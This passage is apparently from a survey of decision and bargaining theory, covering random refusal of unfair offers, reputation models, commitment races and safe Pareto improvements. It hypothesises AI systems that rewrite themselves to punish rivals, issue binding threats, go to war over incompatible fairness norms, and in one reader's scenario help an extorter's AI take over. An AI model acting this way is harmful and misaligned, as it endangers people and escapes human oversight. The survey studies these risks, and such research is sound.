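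Yudkowsky suggests that harshness may make sense when some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose doves accept $3 with 90% probability and other responders accept it with 70% probability. Offering $3 then earns the proposer an average of $6.30 from doves and $4.90 from the others. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than by offering $5.

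The mild policy in the table fails with even fewer doves. If just 1% of responders are doves who always accept $4, a proposer that can't identify them averages slightly more than $5 by keeping $6. If the other responders refused $4 half the time, keeping $6 wouldn't average more than $5 until over two thirds of all responders were doves. But agents with honest disagreements about fairness would then lose half their deals.

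### Other games

Advocates of random refusal apply it to other games as well. Let F be what the demanding player would get from a fair agreement, T what it gets if the responder gives in, and D what it gets if the responder refuses. The responder gives in with probability just under

*p* = (F − D) / (T − D)

In the version of Chicken given earlier, both drivers get 3 if they both swerve. A driver that has committed to daring gets 4 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash, so the other should swerve slightly less than three quarters of the time to keep the committed driver's average below 3. If a crash instead gives each driver -100, a successful dare gives 5, and a fair outcome gives 2, the probability of swerving rises to just under 102/105, or about 97%. A small chance of refusal is enough because a crash is so bad for the daring driver. An agent that never gave in would crash every time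 it met a committed driver, instead of about 3% of the time.

A responder that doesn't know the other side's payoffs can't do this calculation, and advocates advise it to refuse outright. This seems dangerous if the other side may have already committed, since refusing could bring disaster without deterring anyone. The advice also applies only to threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. A bank that repossesses houses when borrowers stop paying is protecting its own money, so a borrower who ignored its warnings would lose the house.

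Other people must also know the odds of refusal before they make their demands. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his boss before his annual review how likely he was to stay at the company after each outcome: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed.

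He worked in financial risk analysis, and one reader warned that colleagues elsewhere might see this as a nasty trick. Another reader imagined a proposer replying to such a list that it has already locked in its offer and hopes the dice go well. The responder must then decide whether to follow a policy that can no longer influence the offer.

### When some proposers cannot respond

To see how much this matters, suppose that a share *s* of proposers have bound themselves to keep $6 whatever the responder does. The rest foresee the responder's policy and make whichever offer is best for them. The responder can't tell the two kinds apart, so it needs one policy for both. It might consider three:

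- **Accept everything.** Proposers who foresee this offer $1, and those that have bound themselves offer $4. The responder averages 1 + 3*s*.
- **Accept $4 or more, and refuse lower offers often enough to deter them.** Every proposer offers $4, so the responder gets $4.
- **Randomise as Yudkowsky suggests.** Proposers who foresee this offer $5. The responder accepts $4 from the others about five times in six, which is worth $3.33. It averages 5 − 1.67*s*.

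Yudkowsky's policy beats accepting everything unless *s* exceeds 6/7 (about 86%). But few responders would choose to accept $1 from everyone. Compared with the policy of accepting $4 or more, Yudkowsky's does better only if *s* is below 60%.

The value of *s* may depend on how responders behave. If they always accept $4, proposers gain a dollar by binding themselves to keep $6, so more of them will do so. If responders randomise, a proposer that binds itself averages slightly less than $5 and gains nothing. This gives responders a further reason to randomise, provided proposers learn how responders behave before deciding whether to bind themselves.

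Now suppose that no proposer can foresee this responder's policy. Some offer $4 and others $5, depending on how they expect responders in general to behave. The responder gets $4 from an unfair offer if it always accepts and $3.33 on average if it randomises, so Yudkowsky's policy no longer has any advantage. To the responder, a proposer that knows nothing about it is the same as one that has bound itself, so *s* is effectively 100%.

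FDT also recommends taking the $4 here, because the offer doesn't depend on the responder's decision function. The responder has a reason to refuse only if its refusal will affect somebody else, such as a later proposer who hears about it, and a causal agent would have the same reason.

People seem to take into account whether the proposer had a choice. When experimenters forbid the proposer to offer more than $2, responders accept $2 much more often than when the proposer could have offered more. Yudkowsky thinks LDT agents would also accept $2 in that case. But if responders make allowances for proposers who had no choice, other proposers will want to look as though they had none. For example, a company may leave complaints to staff who can't authorize refunds, so that arguing with them is pointless.

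### Pretending to be obstinate

Economists have studied what happens when a few agents really are obstinate and others can imitate them. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson consider a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs an ordinary store more than sharing the market would, but there is a small chance that this store prefers to fight. An ordinary store may then fight early on, at a loss, so that later competitors will think it might prefer to fight.

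Even a tiny chance that a store prefers fighting over a market to sharing it can deter competitors. Suppose one store in a thousand has this preference, and a competitor would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from entering unopposed. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, competitors stay out until only nine towns remain. If there are 100 towns, the store has the first 91 to itself, even though it would almost certainly rather share a market than fight over it.

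*Factors of extortion scenarios* also finds that carrying out a threat can make later threats more credible, while giving in encourages others to try extortion. It predicts that the damage to a threatener's reputation will outweigh the gain in credibility in most cases, but says the balance is far from clear.

Bargaining can fail even if nobody is naturally obstinate. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford considers bargainers who try to commit to a demand before they know how costly it will be to back down. In a simplified version of his model, two bargainers can each try to commit to taking $8 of the $10, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, it gets $8 and the other gets $2. If neither succeeds, they get $5 each, and if both succeed, they get nothing.

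Trying to commit raises a bargainer's average payoff from $5 to $6.50 if the other bargainer doesn't try, and from $3.50 to $3.75 if the other does. Both therefore try, and a quarter of the time they get nothing. Each averages $3.75, but would have averaged $5 if neither had tried.

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analyse how obstinacy can delay a deal. Suppose two bargainers each demand $6, and either can concede at any time and take $4. A deal loses 1% of its value with each day of delay. One bargainer in a hundred will never concede, and the others can pretend that they never will.

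For an ordinary bargainer, waiting another day costs 4 cents, which is 1% of the $4 it could take now. It gains $2 if the other side concedes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 2% chance of conceding each day. In equilibrium, each side concedes at this rate, and they take about 25 days on average to reach a deal. Anyone who has not conceded after about 230 days must be truly obstinate. Ordinary bargainers average $4, the same as if they had conceded at once, because delay uses up the rest of what they could have gained.

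A bargainer with a stronger reputation for obstinacy does better. If Ann has a 1% chance of being obstinate and Bob a 5% chance, Ann concedes immediately about 80% of the time. If she didn't, everyone would eventually be sure that Bob was obstinate while she might still be bluffing, and she would then have no reason to hold out. Ann averages $4, while Bob averages $5.60 because he is slightly more likely to be obstinate.

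Abreu and Gul also find that the delay disappears as truly obstinate bargainers become very rare, if the others have a wide enough range of demands to imitate. Equally patient bargainers then split the money about evenly. If one discounts future money at half the other's rate, it gets about two thirds. Causal agents can therefore reach an even split without a shared idea of fairness or any link between their decisions, but only if they are equally patient.

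### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has another argument against giving in to threats. He says a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because it could behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish agents for making decisions in particular ways.

*Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma* adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in an example it credits to Yudkowsky. If either player chooses Nuke, both get −100. The players can read each other's code, or they have a record of doing what they say. One player might threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect if the threat works. The paper calls this tactic "nuclear blackmail". With the payoffs given earlier, a victim who gives in gets 0 and the blackmailer gets 5.

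Nobody gains by threatening a rock that always defects, because it can't respond. If the other player also defects, the rock gets a payoff of 1, which is more than a victim of blackmail gets. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to respond to offers but not to threats. Such an agent would be safe from blackmail and could still get 3 by agreeing to mutual cooperation.

A LessWrong post, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), challenges this with the example of a blackmailer who nukes rocks too. He is willing to take the occasional −100 to show his other victims that turning themselves into rocks won't save them. An agent that meets him must choose between 0 and −100. The question in the post is whether an LDT agent would give in.

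This blackmailer might fall under Yudkowsky's exception, since he accepts a loss to punish agents that ignore threats. But the principle would then give no guidance on how to respond to the most dangerous threats.

The blackmailer gains 5 from each victim who gives in and loses 100 from each who refuses. If he can't tell in advance who will refuse, blackmail beats mutual defection only if fewer than 3.8% of his targets refuse, and beats mutual cooperation only if fewer than 1.9% do. He could accept more refusals early on if carrying out his threats frightened enough later victims into giving in, as in Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model.

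An agent can deter the blackmailer without always refusing, as a rock would. Under the formula for other games, it would give in with probability just under 103/105, or about 98.1%. The blackmailer would then average slightly less than the 3 he could get by cooperating, so he would have no reason to target an agent whose policy he knew. If he had committed anyway, the agent would lose 1.9 on average, compared with 100 for a rock. But if he committed without knowing anything about the agent's policy, its refusals would not have deterred him, and the agent would do better to give in every time.

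*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each name a sum of money. Both get what they named if the total is no more than $10, and otherwise they get nothing. If one player is a rock with $9 painted on it, an agent using logical decision theory (LDT) asks for $1, so the rock gets $9. An LDT agent playing against its own copy can't average more than $5, so the rock does better against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

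The argument extends to any agent. If an agent always asks for $1 against the $9 rock, the rock does better against that agent than the agent does against its own copy. If the agent sometimes asks for more, it averages less than $1 against the $9 rock, and a rock with $1 painted on it would do better. So, as among programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no agent does best against every opponent.

An LDT agent would refuse to give way to a $9 rock if it knew that somebody had made the rock to exploit it, so an agent can't count on profiting by becoming one. Only a rock that nobody put there for that purpose gets the $9. One reader objected that the game is unfair because it treats agents differently according to how they came to act as they do. Another pointed out that if somebody put the rock there, the agent is really playing against that person.

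Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. A farmer should not reject the harvest from a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But he thinks that if somebody designed a robot to refuse any offer below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time. Otherwise, other agents would gain by turning themselves into such robots.

To apply this distinction, an agent has to know where the rock or robot came from. If it can't tell, it again has to estimate how many of its counterparts would have made the same demand regardless of its policy. Suppose a share *s* of its counterparts are natural $9 rocks, and the rest foresee its policy. Accepting $1 from everyone yields $1, while randomising yields about 5 − 4.45*s*. Randomising is better unless more than about 90% are natural rocks.

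### Whether a fair policy settles bargaining

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni uses "Fair Policy" to mean making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this policy would solve bargaining problems only if practically all capable agents adopted it, or if those who didn't would choose the best response to it, and he doubts that either condition would hold.

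His doubts about shared decision procedures count against near-universal adoption. He adds that agents may have to bargain over high stakes before they are extremely capable, so we can't assume they will have found the best method by then.

An agent that uses the Fair Policy refuses to let its policy depend on the other side's, to avoid exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why it should expect the other side to be more accommodating and choose a best response to its policy. A proposer might also reason that many responders will accept an unfair demand if it is unconditional, and so commit to one without considering this responder's policy. Such a proposer belongs to the share *s* that the policy can't influence.

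Defenders of the policy can reply that a proposer who has committed to keeping $6 gains nothing by it, because it averages less than $5. This shows that nobody can exploit the responder, but the responder still gets nothing in a sixth of its encounters with such proposers. That may be acceptable when $10 is at stake, but it would be disastrous if every refusal started a war.

The proposer doesn't have to be foolish to end up in this position either. If it believed that 80% of responders would always accept $4 and that the rest would use Yudkowsky's policy, it would expect about $5.80 from committing to keep $6. The commitment was a good bet when the proposer made it, even if the responder it meets then refuses. The Fair Policy removes the incentive to make such bets only if proposers expect nearly everyone to follow it, or can recognise those who do.

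DiGiovanni also examines another of Yudkowsky's proposals, for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair and, if the other rejects it, moves down a list of alternatives. An agent's list might begin with 100 points for each side, followed by 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. At each step, the agent gives up more points than the other side does. If both do this, they should meet at an outcome that wastes some points but is better than fighting. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

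DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure has these advantages once both sides have accepted it, but thinks one side might decline. He imagines Friendly, an AI system that shares human values, bargaining with Clippy, one that doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind conflict much and is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure. If Clippy accepts the procedure, Friendly will no longer have to fear a costly conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines.

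Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy opts out. But Clippy would then need to know what Friendly would have demanded in the second case, and DiGiovanni thinks claims about what an agent would have done may be especially hard to prove.

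## Races to commit first, and whether updatelessness ends them

If a responder gives in to every demand it believes is fixed, anyone who expects to deal with it has a reason to fix a demand beforehand. The responder has a similar reason to commit to refusing before it hears any demands. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that these incentives could push even very capable agents into a commitment race, in which each tries to commit before it learns what the others have done.

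### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than usual. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because giving in then has better consequences than resisting. He therefore describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, but it may do little to restrain them if the stakes in a single encounter are high enough.

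Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. In Chicken, each driver wants to be the first to throw her steering wheel out the window where the other can see it. But the earlier an agent commits, the less it knows about the world and the other party. Kokotajlo thinks the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

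Agents race to commit first only when a commitment works by changing somebody else's behaviour. *Precommitments* (2026), a LessWrong post, opens with Odysseus, whose crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This commitment guards against his own later choices, so he would gain nothing by making it earlier.

Hasty commitments can clash even when neither side means to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

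Suppose, for example, that the two systems, A and B, must share 10 units of energy. A could use all 10, but B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most it could use, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and B has adopted Nash, A asks for 6.67 and B asks for 5. These demands exceed the 10 units available, and each system regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet many years after they committed and end up in all-out war.

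One might object that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are that capable. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system might bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and that others may find its threats easier to believe and harder to punish. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly that would have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

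### What "first" means

In Kokotajlo's account, a commitment comes first if the other agent learns of it before choosing, even if it is made later. Agents learn about one another while making their own choices, and each yields to the commitments it knows of when it chooses. Suppose an AI system predicts in 2035 that somebody will build a stubborn system in 2040 that demands $9 out of every $10. If the older system plans to accept $1, the younger one has in effect committed first, although it doesn't exist yet.

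Since prediction counts as learning, an agent may learn something that makes it give way just by reasoning about what a counterpart is likely to do. It can therefore have a reason to commit before it has thought for very long.

One reader pointed out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold so that she isn't swayed by seeing her opponent throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is itself rather like a commitment, because the driver must then act on whatever she believed beforehand. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each believes the other will probably swerve.

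In 1984, Parfit described a case in which the later commitment wins. Two people share a desert island and can read each other's characters. One always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and uses it to force the other to work for him. The slave then turns himself into someone who always ignores threats. The bully has to keep renewing his threat, and he has no reason to once he sees the change. The slave committed himself after the bully did, but before the bully's next decision. Parfit adds that the bully was foolish not to have threatened in advance to disregard any such change. In the sequel, the bully briefly forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

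### Whether updateless agents have to race

An updateless agent might seem to have no need to hurry. When it meets a threat, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and do that. One reader of Kokotajlo's post described this as being able to travel back in logical time. The agent gets the benefit of an early commitment without having to commit while still ignorant.

Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what "beforehand" means here. The agent is supposed to imagine choosing before the situation arose, but with its present intelligence, which includes much that it has learned since, such as how often such threats occur. If it keeps all this knowledge, it may give in to a threat as an ordinary agent would, but if it discards too much, it is choosing from ignorance again. Kokotajlo had come across several ways of deciding what the agent should keep, and recalled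 that they all failed. In *The Commitment Races problem* he compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself to it.

Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, shows how this can end badly. Suppose an updateless agent originally believes that the other driver will swerve with probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Daring is worth 4*p*, and swerving is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so daring is better ex ante if *p* is greater than one half. If two updateless agents both start with *p* = 0.6, each values daring at 2.4 and swerving at 2.2, so they both dare, crash and get nothing.

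Each agent could instead have planned to swerve if it saw the other commit to daring, and to dare otherwise. Against a driver who swerves 60% of the time regardless, this flexible policy is worth 2.8, which is better than 2.4. The trouble is that a driver who knows about the policy will dare, and leave the agent with 1. A driver who knows that the agent will dare no matter what will swerve, and the agent will get 4. Let *k* be the probability that the other driver learns of the agent's policy and adapts to it:

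Dare no matter what: 4*k* + 2.4(1 − *k*)

Respond to the other driver: *k* + 2.8(1 − *k*)

Daring no matter what is better if *k* is more than about 12%. So if two agents each see a modest chance of being read, each will decide to ignore what it learns about the other.

The functional part of FDT could still lead them to swerve. Suppose that, with probability *r*, the other driver's choice comes from the same computation as the agent's, and that otherwise the other driver swerves 60% of the time. Swerving is then worth 3*r* + 2.2(1 − *r*) and daring 2.4(1 − *r*), so swerving is better if *r* is more than about 6%. But this relies on the disputed links between similar agents. Updatelessness by itself only makes each driver stick to the plan that was best given its original beliefs.

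### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto argues that agents can't fully escape this problem. An agent that lets its choice depend on what it learns about another agent can avoid crashes, but it gives the other agent some control over what it does. Ignoring this information preserves its bargaining power, but it may then be acting on false beliefs.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can safely read anything, but it must still use its original beliefs to decide which information will affect its actions. An agent that initially believes others usually yield will plan to ignore evidence that a particular opponent won't, while a more pessimistic agent will plan to respond to that evidence. Agents with different starting beliefs can therefore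 adopt incompatible policies, even though each chose correctly given its beliefs.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, others can still influence that decision as long as it depends on what the agent has learned. If it doesn't, the agent is simply updateless.

One reader proposed a compromise in which an agent accepts the results of its own calculations but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they calculate. The reader accepted that the agent would sometimes lose out, for example in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin flip.

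Greater intelligence may not remove the difficulty. Soto observes that as a Go program improves, it becomes more likely to beat a person but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily avoid commitment races.

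### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of a relevant possibility, which is different from thinking of it and being unsure. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider such agents in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded one works out what probabilities it should have started with if it had thought of the possibility then, and follows the policy that those probabilities favour.

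In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and knows exactly how she will respond. If she would dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. Some predictors may be "crazy" and always dare. If the probability of meeting one is *c*, Alice's expected payoff is −10*c* from always daring and −1 from swerving when the predictor dares, so she should always dare if *c* is less than 10%.

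Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare whatever happens, and is surprised when the predictor dares. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded, she realizes that he may be crazy, and swerves provided she concludes that she should have given crazy predictors a probability above 10% from the start.

Open-mindedness protects Alice against crazy predictors but lets ordinary ones exploit her. An ordinary predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs and avoid this kind of exploitation. They would rather follow that policy and accept some exploitation.

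This corrects for possibilities an agent overlooked, but it doesn't help the two drivers who crashed because each put the chance of the other swerving at 0.6, since both had already considered that the other might dare. Macé and colleagues also leave open how an agent should choose its revised probabilities. They add that an open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded, for instance because others could then simulate its policy more easily and so would take it more seriously.

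LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly, to cover theories that let an agent revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The agent can then learn in a way that ordinary updateless agents can't. Demski gives the example of an agent that pays up in a counterfactual mugging. A week later, the predictor returns and asks for more money over the same coin toss. By the agent's original beliefs, paying again is as good a deal as it was the first time.

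### Whether any simple theory would do

Yudkowsky has argued that only foolish agents get into commitment races, since a sensible one would refuse unfair demands at random, often enough to make them unprofitable. Soto pointed out that a bargainer could apply the same method to ideas of fairness, by punishing others more harshly the further their idea was from its own. This would give them a reason to adopt its idea.

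Wei Dai, whose proposal led to updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that everyone might simply try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or combine racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

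Kokotajlo suspects that no simple rule like CDT, EDT or updateless decision theory would do well among many different agents that can study one another and modify themselves. He thinks most people might outperform the best such rule. He suggests considering messier designs, such as an agent that maximises expected utility but won't do anything it recognises as letting itself be exploited. Such an agent might also put off thinking about what hostile agents could commit to until it had found a good way to bargain. Like random refusal, a rule against being exploited wouldn't deter bullies who had already committed, and he accepts that they could badly harm an agent even if they gained nothing by it.

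He is still fairly optimistic. Agents that evolve or learn from their surroundings probably don't begin as pure consequentialists, and they are likely to have picked up defences against exploitation. The more agents have such defences, the less a bully gains. High stakes can also help. If a crash in Chicken has a payoff of -100 for each driver instead of 0, daring beats swerving only if the other driver is more than 99% likely to swerve.

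Kokotajlo also points out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to develop their own norms and institutions, and to manage them better than people do. One reader doubted this because people often give in to threats, and AI systems that learned from people might do the same. The reader added that exploitation could become much worse, since a bully might demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over.

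DiGiovanni likewise expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* he calls the usual arguments for this overconfident. Kokotajlo's optimism seems reasonable for most encounters, but it is less reassuring about the rare agent that has little to lose, or one that makes a commitment before it has learned any of these defences.

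### Slowing the race

Some remedies aim to make speed matter less. Under the *boomerang protocol*, agents register their commitments with a shared institution, such as a blockchain network or an international body, and no commitment becomes binding until a fixed period ends. Before then, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent that registered later may make its decision conditional on the earlier agent's.

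Suppose that one second after the race begins, Alice registers a commitment to dare. A second later, Bob registers the same commitment without having seen hers. Normally they would crash, but a one-minute delay gives Bob time to notice the clash and submit a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves. The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise each driver would rush to announce that it wasn't backing down. The delay also gives them time to find a better outcome. For example, both might stop, with Bob declaring Alice the braver driver and paying her a small sum.

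The protocol still leaves one initial race, to register first. It also works only if agents can't easily commit themselves elsewhere. For example, an agent might pay a trusted go-between to vouch for its sealed decision, or refuse to withdraw to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The institution also has to establish who committed first in time, which it can't do for agents that never make contact and settle their policies by predicting one another.

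In April 2025 another writer argued that superintelligent agents could easily solve the problem. An agent needs to commit before it models the other party, but it can choose when to start modelling, so it has plenty of time to think. If the two commitments still clash, graduated penalties limit the damage. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, only three points less than an even split. But the penalties grow quickly with larger demands, and if both sides demanded 60%, each would be left with 20%.

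A day after making the proposal, the writer gave it only a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party too accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the writer reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that agents can avoid being influenced in this way. That left the suggestion that graduated penalties could stop a small clash from turning into a disaster.

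### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play a game so that each ends up at least as well off as they would have been, however they would have played it. It isn't meant to prevent incompatible demands. The systems that disagreed about 10 units of energy could benefit from one without settling which division was fair, because they would only need a less destructive substitute for war.

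An early version of the idea was the *surrogate goal*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that others will threaten that instead of what it already cared about. For example, it might come to mind losing a worthless token exactly as much as losing a factory. A blackmailer can then extract as much by threatening the token, and if he carries out the threat, the factory survives.

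Agents may, however, behave differently if they know that a clash will harm them less. Suppose two drivers agree that if both dare, they will stop before they crash and get 1 each. If their choices stay the same, the agreement leaves neither worse off, and two drivers who would have crashed now get 1 each instead of 0. But if the other driver swerves with probability *p*, daring is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while swerving is still worth 1 + 2*p*. Daring is therefore better if there is any chance that the other will swerve. Two drivers who would have swerved and got 3 each may now both dare and get only 1 each.

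*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) focuses on this incentive problem. An agent that expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict may demand more, and a counterpart that foresees this will refuse to take part. The counterpart might therefore insist that the agent make the same demands whether or not the counterpart takes part. It might also insist that the agent's demands not depend on whether the agent *expects* it to take part, which is harder to arrange.

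Surrogate goals may avoid the problem if an agent adopts one before it decides what to demand. An agent that really minds losing the token has as much reason as before to keep its demands moderate. But an agent that fixes its demands first, then hands the bargaining to a successor that cares about the token, can ask for more because it knows the factory is safe. The order of commitments therefore matters again, and an agent has a reason to adopt its surrogate goal early and to hold back its demands until it has done so.

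Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. Even determining whether one exists can be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give efficient methods for some cases but show that others are NP-hard, so no known method is always fast for them.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. One reader asked why powerful systems wouldn't work this out themselves, and what researchers could learn about them by testing current models. DiGiovanni answered that general progress in AI might not produce careful reasoning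 about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and that researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones.

The agenda proposes testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on how. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first such tests and a benchmark under construction. It also says that the Center has so few people for this work that progress is being held back.

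## Which procedures evolution, learning and competition select

An agent may never choose its own decision procedure. Evolution, training or competition may select it instead, by multiplying agents that do well and removing those that do badly. Advocates of FDT often point out that FDT agents earn more money in Newcomb's problem, and conclude that such agents will become common.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

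Philosophers call the appeal to money "why ain'cha rich?", after a 1981 paper by David Lewis, a two-boxer. Lewis imagined one-boxers taunting him with their millions. He replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people, so two-boxers never had any choice about having a million. By the time they chose, no million was available to them.

Lewis defended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as the rational act, but he didn't deny that one-boxers end up richer. If richer agents had more offspring, selection would favor one-boxers even if Lewis was right about rationality.

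People can also define success in a way that guarantees their own theory succeeds. In 2014 Daniel Hintze argued that updateless decision theory succeeds more often than its rivals. DiGiovanni objects that this follows trivially, because Hintze defines success as maximising expected utility ex ante, which is what an updateless agent does. DiGiovanni cites a 2018 paper by Adam Bales for what seems to be a contrary view, but isn't sure how much they disagree.

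A forecast about selection can avoid this problem by counting money or offspring, but the count still depends on whether the agents share the same luck. In counterfactual mugging, agents that pay come out ahead as a group if the predictor tosses a separate coin for each of them. If she tosses one coin for all of them and it lands tails, every agent that pays loses $100, and none wins the reward for heads that would offset the loss.

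### Taking money from a causal agent

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021), describes a causal agent that loses money it already had, whereas Lewis could say that the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never had access to the million. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

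The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes. So for at least one box, he must think there is at most a 50% chance that she expected him to buy it. That box has at least an even chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50. Since it costs $1, CDT tells him to buy it. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left the box empty, so he loses 25 cents on average. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing.

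In a second version, the buyer hears about the sale a day before it opens, after the seller has filled the boxes, and he can pay 20 cents to stay out of it. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays and is certain to lose money, although he could have gone to the sale and bought nothing.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the 20 cents pays for a binding device. If the buyer could bind himself for free, he would lose nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said much the same about Eve and the apple, and Meacham's answer applies here too. An agent who follows the rule of doing what he would have bound himself to do keeps the money without paying for a device.

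The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee the toss, the box he buys has at least an even chance of holding $3, and he gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller can therefore profit only from causal agents that she can predict and that have no easy way to bind themselves. Even these agents might learn to stop buying. If three quarters of the boxes he buys turn out to be empty, the buyer will learn from experience that a box is worth only 75 cents.

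### Topper's simulated populations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) put agents with different decision theories into simulated populations. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with higher earners more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. One agent in a thousand also changed to a random type.

The first game was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always cooperated, a third always defected (as causal agents would), and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time.

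Topper assumed that two FDT agents always act alike if they receive the same signal. An FDT agent then does best to cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, and to defect otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT later took over the population.

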